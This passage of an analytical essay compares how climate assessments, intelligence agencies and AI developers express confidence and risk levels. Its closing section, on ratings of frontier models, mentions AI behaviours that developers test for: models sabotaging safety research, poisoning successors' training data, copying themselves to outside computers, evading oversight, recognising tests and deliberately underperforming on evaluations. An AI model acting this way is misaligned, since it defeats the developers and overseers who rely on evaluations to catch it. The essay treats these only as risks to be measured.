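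Placing risk levels on a temperature scale also lets researchers using the database average or rank the temperatures at which risks pass from "moderate" to "high", though they cannot average the labels themselves. Marbaix and colleagues found that, excluding cases with high adaptation, half of the assessed risk levels rise from moderate to high between 1.5°C and about 2–2.3°C. This figure counts every ember equally, so a risk that a chapter splits into five embers counts five times.

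### Do authors use the terms consistently?

In the sixth assessment's chapter on the embers, "confidence" sometimes depends on the width of the temperature range as well as on the evidence. The chapter gives high confidence that the risk from extreme weather passes from moderate to high between 1.0°C and 1.5°C. At medium confidence, the upper limit would be 1.3°C. The land report also balanced width against confidence, seeking the narrowest range that it could support with the highest confidence.

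A wider range is more likely to contain the true value, just as a 90% interval is wider than a 50% interval. If authors report higher confidence because a range is wider, confidence works as a rough probability, although the 2010 guidance says that readers should not interpret it as one. Authors could avoid mixing probability with evidence quality by giving every range the same probability of containing the true value, for example 66%, and using confidence only to rate the evidence.

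The temperature ranges have two meanings. The range for coral reefs and other unique systems covers a transition that "begins" at one temperature and is complete at another, as if the risk increased gradually. The range for extreme weather is a best estimate with lower and upper estimates, as if it were uncertain where a single threshold lies. Avalanche forecasters' rectangles are ambiguous in the same way, because they can show either variation or uncertainty.

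In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood (2020) analysed the language of three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on oceans and ice. Authors' use of confidence terms had already increased significantly in earlier reports, and it kept increasing in these three. Critics had complained that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the fifth assessment, and that the differences between the framework's three scales were unclear. More frequent use of confidence terms doesn't solve either problem, and may only mean that authors choose the scale that commits them to the least.

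Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* and found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than other experts did. Because the embers combine physical hazards with ecological and social impacts, experts may apply "high confidence" differently in different parts of the same assessment, even when they agree on the evidence.

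A confidence level on its own can also add little to a vague finding. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement in a Working Group II summary amounts to little more than "we think that". If a finding is only that some risk will increase, adding a confidence level does not tell readers what observation would show it to be wrong.

Most reform proposals would keep separate confidence levels and make them easier to check. Zommers and colleagues recommend a standard elicitation protocol, which authors publish in advance, and a moderator who is neither a chapter author nor one of the experts. They also want every chapter to use the same thresholds for risk levels. Marbaix and colleagues ask authors to record a short description of each risk and the reasons for each transition during the elicitation. With these changes, the next group of authors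 could find out whether new evidence, a new definition or a different group of experts had moved a transition, but not whether the transition is in the right place.

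## Probability and confidence in intelligence reports

In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried out a two-part rating in which analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgement was right and a letter for their confidence in the source material. According to Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can*, the agency's director, Samuel Wilson, wondered why his analysts couldn't express the chances of future events in percentages, as weather forecasters did. The agency dropped the trial. A paper written in 2019 (National Intelligence University, 2024) describes the many later attempts by US agencies to state confidence clearly.

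Intelligence analysts estimate how likely an event is, or how likely a claim about the past is to be true. They discuss consequences but do not grade severity or combine it with likelihood, so their reports have no combined risk level like those used for avalanches or outbreaks. However, they have long used confidence grades, and researchers have run experiments on how people interpret them.

### The US and UK rules

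In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction stated confidence levels without explaining them. The estimate turned out to be badly wrong, and in 2004 Congress required the agencies to review whether their reports properly express uncertainty. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies. British analysts follow the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Both documents divide probability into seven bands:

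| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
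| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The two scales differ most near the middle. An attack with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and would be "likely" under WHO's outbreak manual. The British scale has gaps between its bands and no term for an exactly even chance. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article, argues that few US assessments use the US scale and calls for a new one.

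Under the US directive, analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well they understand the topic. The directive does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence, but it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. For example, instead of "We assess with low confidence that the group will probably attack this month", they may write "The group will probably attack this month. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have only one source." National Intelligence University reports that senior officials had asked confused questions about sentences that combined confidence and likelihood.

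British analysts grade confidence as high, moderate or low using a tool with three categories: the information, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and volatile the situation is. They add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. According to the UK government, confidence can also indicate how susceptible a judgement is to change, which is close to resilience. But a judgement about a volatile situation may change because the situation does, even if analysts understood it well at the time.

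Neither set of rules guarantees that a grade is informative. National Intelligence University says that analysts appear to choose "moderate" by default for most reports. If nearly every judgement has the same grade, readers cannot use it to tell well-founded judgements from poorly founded ones.

### The origin of COVID-19

US agencies think the COVID-19 virus could plausibly have first reached people either from an infected animal or through a laboratory accident. In 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, favoured a natural origin with low confidence, while one agency favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, according to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*. In January 2025, the CIA joined the agencies that favour a research-related origin.

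| Agency | Favoured origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four unnamed agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural | Low in 2021 |
| FBI | Research-related | Moderate since 2021 |
| Department of Energy | Research-related | Low |
| CIA | Research-related since January 2025 | Low |

The agencies often broke their own rule against stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. The 2021 summary says that most of them "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered". The CIA's 2025 statement, which CBS News printed, also put "low confidence" and "more likely" in one sentence. According to Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation, an internal memo from the same month followed the rule, giving the CIA's judgement in one sentence and its low confidence in another. Censors had blacked out the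 second sentence when ODNI first released the memo in June 2026, and readers saw it only after a second release.

The CIA also used none of the directive's terms for likelihood. "More likely than a natural origin" could mean a probability of 51% or 90%. Readers learned how good the CIA thought its evidence was, but not how strongly it favoured one explanation.

In a report carried by Fortune (2025), the Associated Press correctly explained the confidence grade as a sign that the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. The Daily Mail wrote in a headline that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which Science Feedback rated a misrepresentation. The headline left out both the likelihood and the confidence grade, so better wording in the CIA's statement might not have prevented the error.

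Likelihood and confidence can change separately. The CIA adopted its new position after reanalysing existing intelligence, without new information. U.S. Right to Know, which sued for the memo, reports in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* that two unnamed agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting. The CIA is the only agency known to have changed its favoured explanation at that time, so at least one of the two apparently changed only its confidence.

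Agencies can also omit a confidence level they gave earlier, without explaining why. In 2021, most U.S. intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus that causes COVID-19 was not engineered. In 2023, "almost all" agencies made the same judgement, but U.S. Right to Know's *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin* points out that their report gave no confidence level. A reader comparing the two reports cannot tell whether the evidence had improved.

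### The objection that confidence is redundant

Critics of confidence grades argue that a probability already accounts for the analyst's uncertainty. Suppose an informant warns of an attack on an embassy, and analysts think there is a 60% chance that the informant is reliable. The chance of an attack is 90% if the informant is reliable and 10% if not. The overall chance is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%, which is "likely" on both scales.

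The analysts' doubts about the informant have already lowered the estimate from 90% to 58%. If they add "low confidence" because of those doubts, a reader may count them twice by lowering the estimate again. If the analysts think 58% is too high, they should publish a lower number instead of a warning. Binzel made much the same point about the impact probability of the asteroid 2024 YR4.

A second version of the objection is that statements of likelihood and confidence can contradict each other. National Intelligence University gives the example of two imaginary countries, Sylvania and Freedonia. In its view, analysts could plausibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it would be nonsensical to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade. Analysts need good evidence to be nearly certain of something as unusual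 as an invasion, so the same facts determine both the likelihood and the confidence.

However, an estimate based on weak evidence can still give a probability near 100% when the predicted outcome is the normal one. The weaker of the two Beta estimates in the first section gave a 99% chance of no event, although it rested on very little evidence. Analysts with almost no information about Sylvania could likewise say that it will almost certainly not invade tomorrow, because countries rarely invade each other.

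The probability still limits how much confidence can vary, and confidence can vary most when the probability is near the middle of the scale. Like the asteroid's impact probability, a consistent estimate has to equal the average of its possible later values. An estimate of 95% therefore has at most a one in ten chance of falling to 50% or below, while an estimate of 50% could have an even chance of moving to 0 or 100%.

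### What confidence could add

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence behind it. If one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls and another holds them in unknown proportions, the chance of drawing a white ball is one half for both, but the first estimate has more weight. For Keynes, new relevant evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability. He was unsure how much this weight should affect decisions.

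A new report that contradicts an earlier one increases weight in Keynes's sense because it adds evidence, but an intelligence agency might lower its confidence because its sources now disagree.

The philosopher James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), connects weight to resilience, the property in which the two Beta estimates differed. This partly concedes the objection, because someone who knew all of an analyst's probabilities, including what the analyst would believe after each possible discovery, would not need a separate confidence grade. But a report usually gives only one probability, and readers cannot infer the others from it.

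Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that "confidence" has several meanings, and that agencies should separate them:

- Reliability of the evidence: how good the available information is.
- Range of reasonable opinion: how widely informed people could disagree about the probability.
- Responsiveness: how far the estimate could move if new information arrived.

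Responsiveness is the most useful of these to someone deciding whether to wait. It also avoids the double counting, because it does not imply that readers should lower the probability. In the embassy example, analysts could write that an attack is likely, and that checking the informant's record within a day would raise the estimate to about 90% or lower it to about 10%.

The three can differ within a single case. On the origin of COVID-19, the evidence is poor and the agencies disagree. The right information would change the estimates considerably. According to Hart, a 2023 memo said that proof that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would significantly support a laboratory origin. But intelligence officials told the Associated Press that the question may never be resolved, because the Chinese authorities have not cooperated. A president cannot tell from "low confidence"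 whether waiting six months is likely to help. Analysts also have to say which information would matter and whether they can get it.

### Act now or check first?

Suppose evacuating the embassy would cost $40 million, and an attack on the occupied building would cost $100 million. Evacuating is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 40%. The government can also spend $5 million on a one-day check before deciding, and no attack can happen before the check ends.

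In one version of the case, the 58% estimate comes from the single informant, and the check would show whether he is reliable. In the other, several independent sources support the estimate, and the check would move it only to 55% or 61%, with equal probability.

| | One informant | Several independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack now | 58% | 58% |
| Chance after the check | 90% or 10% | 61% or 55% |
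| Expected cost of staying | $58 million | $58 million |
| Expected cost of evacuating now | $40 million | $40 million |
| Expected cost of checking first | $33 million | $45 million |

If the intelligence comes from one informant, the government should check it before deciding. There is a 60% chance that it will then evacuate for $40 million and a 40% chance that it will stay and face an expected loss of $10 million. The average is $28 million, and the $5 million check brings the expected cost to $33 million, which is less than the $40 million cost of evacuating immediately. If the intelligence comes from several sources, the government would evacuate whatever the check showed, so checking would waste $5 million.

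If there is no time for a check, or if the check costs more than $12 million, the most it can save, the government should evacuate whatever the confidence level. Confidence also makes no difference if evacuation costs only $5 million, because the government should then evacuate even if the chance of attack is 10%. An official who treated "low confidence" as a reason to lower 58% to 35% would keep the staff in the embassy and accept an expected loss of $58 million to save $40 million.

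Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill give confidence a larger role in *Climate Change Assessments* (2017). They developed their method for the IPCC's findings, but it applies to other fields too. An assessor gives a narrow probability range with moderate confidence and a wider one with high confidence, instead of a single probability. When the stakes are higher, the decision-maker requires more confidence and so has to consider a wider range of probabilities.

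Suppose analysts say with moderate confidence that the chance a group is planning an attack is between 52% and 64%, and with high confidence that it is between 30% and 80%. The government is considering freezing the group's bank accounts and raiding its base, and each would do more good than harm only if the chance is above 50%. The government might accept moderate confidence for freezing the accounts, and the whole 52% to 64% range is above 50%. A raid could start a war, so the government requires high confidence for it, and the 30% to 80% range extends below 50%. A cautious government would therefore freeze the accounts but not launch the raid, even if it had no chance to learn more.

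Someone who minimizes expected loss would use 58% for both decisions and treat them alike, since both have the same threshold. Confidence would matter only because the government might learn something by waiting. By contrast, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill let confidence affect a decision even when it can't be postponed. Their method can protect a government from relying on a fragile estimate, but somebody has to decide how much confidence each decision requires and what to do when the range supports neither option. The embassy case shows that doing nothing is not always the cautious choice.

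### How people read the words

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, found out by accident how differently people read words for probability. In his 1964 CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had taken it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the text what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

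Later research also found that people differ considerably in what they mean by such words (Dhami, *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, 2018). In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested whether readers follow an official scale, using an online experiment in which 924 people read statements containing the US directive's terms. Without definitions, 32% of their interpretations matched the directive. Printing the range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised this to 66% and was the only format that helped substantially. A link to the full table or a definition that appeared under the mouse pointer made little difference.

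Confidence grades cause a different error. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (2023), by David Irwin and David Mandel, reports two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, the first including 41 intelligence analysts. For both analysts and members of the public, the confidence grade changed their probability estimate more than it changed the width of the range they gave around it. Agencies intend a lower grade to widen that range and leave the estimate roughly the same.

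These results support the practical part of the redundancy objection, since many readers seem to lower a probability when they see "low confidence". The directive's ban on stating probability and confidence in the same sentence may not help these readers much, because someone who thinks both measure the chance of the event can make the same mistake across two sentences.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments were more encouraging. In the first, each of the three meanings of confidence had a distinct influence on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In the second, people with no experience of assessing uncertainty consistently distinguished the three meanings when making political forecasts. These findings are compatible with Irwin and Mandel's if people understand a specific description, such as how far an estimate might move, better than the word "low" alone.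 The experiments show that information about confidence can change decisions, but not that it improves real decisions.

### Would numbers be better?

The UK government prefers words because readers might take "55%" to be more precise than it is. Canadian analysts in a 2015 study by Alan Barnes, which Dhami summarizes, said that numbers suggested false precision and were hard to calculate. They also worried that managers could use numbers to score analysts' performance, although this is an advantage for readers.

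Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, used survey experiments with national security professionals to test whether numerical probabilities make decision-makers act rashly. Professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read probabilities in words, and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them.

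"Overconfidence" here means giving probabilities that are too extreme, for example when only 70 of 100 statements rated 90% likely turn out to be true. It does not refer to how often people choose the grade "high confidence". Mandel and Barnes (2014) found the opposite error in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts were accurate overall, but the analysts tended to express more doubt than their record justified.

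Friedman surveyed about 2,000 national security officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). The questions covered current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and predictions, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a certain date. Officials were overconfident about both. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that this was true of civilians and soldiers, men and women, and Americans and non-Americans. One possible reason for the contrast with the Canadian study is that analysts spend longer on their reports and have colleagues review them, while survey respondents answer alone and often outside their own field.

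Friedman's result weakens the redundancy objection, which assumes that a probability correctly includes the assessor's doubts. If an official's 90% should be 70%, readers need a correction. A confidence grade could provide one only if someone had checked how often judgements with each grade turned out to be wrong, and neither survey of accuracy did this. The US agencies could at least test resilience from their own files, because the directive requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier published ones. Reviewers could group judgements by their original probability and check whether those with low confidence changed more often than those with high confidence.

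## How frontier AI risk is rated now

Intelligence analysts rate likelihood but not severity. The most prominent ratings of frontier AI grade what a model can do rather than what is likely to happen. Other ratings use risk words such as "low", and two expert surveys attach percentages to possible harms. OpenAI and Anthropic rate their own models under policies they wrote themselves: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

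### OpenAI's capability levels

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and rated its cybersecurity capability "Critical", a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases the rating on Astra's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

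This is similar to knowing only an asteroid's energy, which shows how much damage an impact could do but not whether there will be one. The chance of a serious attack using Astra also depends on who can use it, what they want, whether its safeguards stop them, and how well the targets defend themselves.

OpenAI controls some of these factors. Its *Path to Astra* describes a plan to open the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers first, and to more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. If such limits work, Astra could pose less risk than a weaker model that anyone can use for anything. If they failed, the risk would rise, but the level would still be "Critical".

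#### From a precaution to a finding

OpenAI's cyber ratings in 2026 also show what happens when a company includes its uncertainty in the level.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's position | What OpenAI had established |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution | Not that the model was High, only that it might be |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra, before release | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Not that the model was Critical, only that it might be |
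| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Meets the Critical threshold | That the model had the capability |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion the night before its August statement, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

A precautionary rating can be sensible even if the model is probably below the threshold. Suppose extra safeguards cost $5 million, and releasing a Critical model without them would cause an expected loss of $100 million. The safeguards are then worth buying if the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 5%. But a company could write "cannot rule out" whether it thought the chance was 6% or 60%, so readers learn what the company will do but not how likely it thinks the capability is.

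The September rating is based on a measured capability, while the February one was a precaution. If GPT-5.3-Codex was actually below High, capability rose more between it and Astra than the two labels suggest. Anyone who plots the ratings to see how fast AI is improving has to separate precautionary ratings from measured ones.

OpenAI records some changes that leave a model's risk level the same. The system card for Astra, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, has a dated change log. In the September 22 entry, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

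### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic rates risk as well as capability. Its best-documented rating concerns misalignment. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the definition from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: a computation inside a model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model, and if it could plausibly affect what the model does. The definition excludes honest mistakes.

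Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) fixes severity in advance by covering only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". For misalignment, the concern is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. The risk therefore depends on both the chance of sabotage and how much the sabotage would raise the chance of catastrophe. If there were a 1% chance of sabotage, and the sabotage would add 10 percentage points to the chance of a later catastrophe, the model would raise the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

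In one of its risk reports, Anthropic describes the magnitude and likelihood of this harm under separate headings, in words rather than numbers. It says the increase in the chance of later harm could be "very large", and that the likelihood of the sabotage depends on what the models can do and how people use them.

The rating moved from "very low" to "low" in the summer of 2026. On July 24, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still relied on a rating of "very low" for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. The August Risk Report changed the level, and on September 1 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 kept the new one. The exact wording for Opus 5 appears in a post by thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*. In order of publication, the ratings were:

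| Models | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Very low, though with new pathways to harm |
| Claude Opus 5 (thezvi) | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
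| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Low rather than very low |

When Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview posed more risk than earlier models, it kept the risk level the same and added a phrase. In August, after disclosing incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, it raised the level, citing increased uncertainty. A reader who followed only the level would have missed the increase in risk that Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview, and would have taken the August change to mean that the risk had grown, when the company had become less sure of its assessment.

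According to thezvi, the detailed argument in the August report still supports "very low" for the risks it analyses most closely, but Anthropic rounded up to "low" out of caution. Anthropic explained the change in the September card's summary, though readers who saw only the rating would have missed the explanation.

The thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy don't attach a probability to "low" or "very low", so one reader could take "very low" to mean a one in a hundred chance and another could take it to mean one in a million.

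Some ratings also depend on earlier ones. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. It had likewise written no new Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.8, because that model didn't go beyond Mythos Preview. Relying on an earlier rating saves work, but any mistake in that rating carries over to the later models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the "very low" rating for that model was more reassuring than the evidence justified. Its reasons include that the tests may not measure what they are meant to, that models recognize when they are being tested, and that very similar models are used as judges.

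### How the August report builds up its rating

The August report goes further than a single word. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another LessWrong post, explains the structure. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected total catastrophic harm that misaligned computations would cause after its safeguards have done their work. This is an expected loss, and the report divides it into three parts:

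- harm from misalignment that arises by itself and acts through one of eight listed pathways, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself to outside computers;
- harm from misalignment that arises by itself and acts in some other way;
- harm from misalignment that a person or another model has deliberately engineered.

For the eight pathways, Anthropic separates misalignment it already knows about from severe misalignment it might have missed. The missed kind could be pervasive, appearing across many inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in certain situations. Each contribution to the risk is the product of the probability of the misalignment, the amount of harm it would do, and the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.

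| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if present | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with probability | Low |

Readers can't multiply these words to get an expected loss. In the middle row, "very low" could mean one in 10,000 or one in 100, and everything in the row is compatible with both readings. If the harm would be 100 million deaths and safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of it, the expected loss is 3,000 deaths under the first reading and 300,000 under the second.

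The factors are also not independent. Much of the argument relies on the claim that current models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that would expose them. If that claim is wrong, hidden misalignment is more likely and the safeguards are less likely to catch it.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the models lack covert capabilities. If they lack them, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 0.1% and the safeguards miss 5% of the harm. If they have them, the chance of misalignment is 5% and the safeguards miss 80%. The average chance of misalignment is then 0.59% and the average share of harm missed is 12.5%, which multiply to about 0.07%. The correct figure, worked out for each case and then averaged, is about 0.4%, more than five times as high, and rating each factor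 "low" on its own hides this difference.

The blogger thezvi points out a simpler problem with Anthropic's overall risk rating, which had to be at least "low" because Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment "low" and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic's conclusions about the other parts, and its confidence in them, could not have brought the overall rating below that.

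He also doubts that Anthropic would notice hidden misalignment, since it didn't discover until a later review that its models had unintended internet access in one set of evaluations. But he calls the report a moderately positive update overall, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of information it didn't have to.

### Two ways of handling doubt in one report

Anthropic treated weaker evidence differently elsewhere in the same report. It kept the risk from automated AI research and development at "low". According to a Benzinga story carried by Webull, it was less confident in that rating than in previous reports because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that the models score too well for the tests to register improvements.

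The loss of confidence raised the risk level for misalignment but not for automated research, where it was reported alongside an unchanged level. Both risks are rated "low", but only the misalignment rating already allows for doubt, so readers have to make that allowance themselves for automated research.

A model meets the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if gains in computing and algorithms normally amount to a ninefold increase in a year, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold increase. This threshold is unusually precise and easier to check than most, but it covers capability and progress, so how "low" the resulting risk is remains a judgement.

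Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Mythos 5.1 meets the lower one, CB-1, because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The August report rated the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Offensive cyber capability has no chapter or formal rating in the report, although it drove more of the changes than anything else, according to the same post.

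Anthropic has also corrected one rating in hindsight, which is rare on any scale. In February it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low". It later found that its weapons filters had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company has since raised its February rating to "low". Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A single undetected failure is good evidence about how many others there might be, and Anthropic had not allowed for any on those platforms in its original rating.

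### Who checks the ratings

Outside reviewers have examined some of Anthropic's ratings. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their assessment of Opus 4 with an internal review and an independent one by METR, which tests frontier models. The pilot also stated a "moderate" confidence level, according to a summary, *Sabotage Risk Report*.

METR also reviewed the automated-research section of the February 2026 Risk Report, which rated that risk "very low". Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and so posed little risk of automating research generally. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of the relevant tests were already saturated, so the main evidence was an internal survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had agreed, and had been a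 random sample of their colleagues, up to about 17% of the others could have disagreed (at the 95% confidence level). The staff know the models well, but they also work for the company being rated.

Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, has had the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports since April 2026. The Trust didn't request one for the August report, in which the misalignment rating changed. METR did test Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic describes its findings as consistent with the "low" rating for automated research, but testing a model doesn't review the argument that leads from the tests to a rating.

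### Do capability thresholds imply too much confidence?

The companies give a practical reason for rating capabilities. Google DeepMind proposed in its February 2025 framework to trace the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and to set its thresholds at the minimum capabilities each would require. OpenAI described the categories in its 2023 framework as "tripwires" for the catastrophic scenarios it could reasonably envision. If a model lacks an ability that a scenario requires, the scenario can't happen, so nobody has to estimate how many people would attempt it, which helps when there are no past catastrophes to count.

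The reasoning holds only if the list of scenarios is complete and the tests don't miss the ability. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that companies write as though both were true. They reviewed five frameworks published up to March 2025 and inserted the qualifications they thought were missing. For example, they changed Anthropic's statement that a standard "is appropriate" for its models to say that Anthropic believes it is. They also argue that test results show the least a model can do, because a later user may get more out of it and a capable model may deliberately underperform.

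The size of this problem depends on how often tests miss a capability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and that tests detect the capability 90% of the time when it is present and never give a false positive. If the model passes, there is still a 2.4% chance that it has the capability. If the model can hide the capability so that the tests detect it only half the time, the chance is 11%. A company would report "below the threshold" in both cases.

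Collman and colleagues want companies to publish such probabilities, including for dangers nobody has thought of, and to say what total risk would make them stop. They compare AI developers with NASA, which often publishes estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure. Their view that building a superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster is much more contested, but their criticism doesn't depend on it. A developer that thinks the risk is tiny could answer by publishing its estimate and its reasons.

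A number can also be badly wrong, as the surveys of overconfident national security officials showed. Anthropic's policy gives a related reason for staying general. The company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

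Anthropic has also addressed part of the criticism since 2025. Its August report includes a term for unlisted pathways and explains which claims Anthropic is unsure of. But according to the LessWrong post on the risk model, the argument for rating that term "low" is essentially that the company tried its best to think of pathways.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which the researchers think requires both a probability and a severity. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. A company that adopted all of the twelve companies' best practices would score 54%.

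These percentages measure written commitments, not safety, since a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers all worked at SaferAI when they did the study, and one of them helped write the framework that the criteria come from, so a low score partly means that a company organized its policy differently from that framework. But this difference can't easily explain the finding about risk tolerance, because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" have no agreed meaning under any framework.

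### What the EU code asks for

EU rules give these documents some legal weight. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can show it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

The safety chapter of the Code, published in July 2025, asks signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from each systemic risk. A capability level such as "Critical" is therefore not a complete estimate. Signatories may give the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers, so a rating like "low" is an allowed format even if nobody has defined the word.

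The Code handles uncertainty mainly through a safety margin. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to allow for the possibility that tests understate what a model can do and that people get around its safeguards. They also have to describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasons for accepting the risk. These conditions resemble CDC's list of findings that would change its bird flu rating. They can be more useful than a confidence grade if they are specific.

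### What outside experts estimate

Expert surveys are the main source of explicit probabilities for harm from AI. For MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity for each of 24 risks, with and without measures to reduce the risk.

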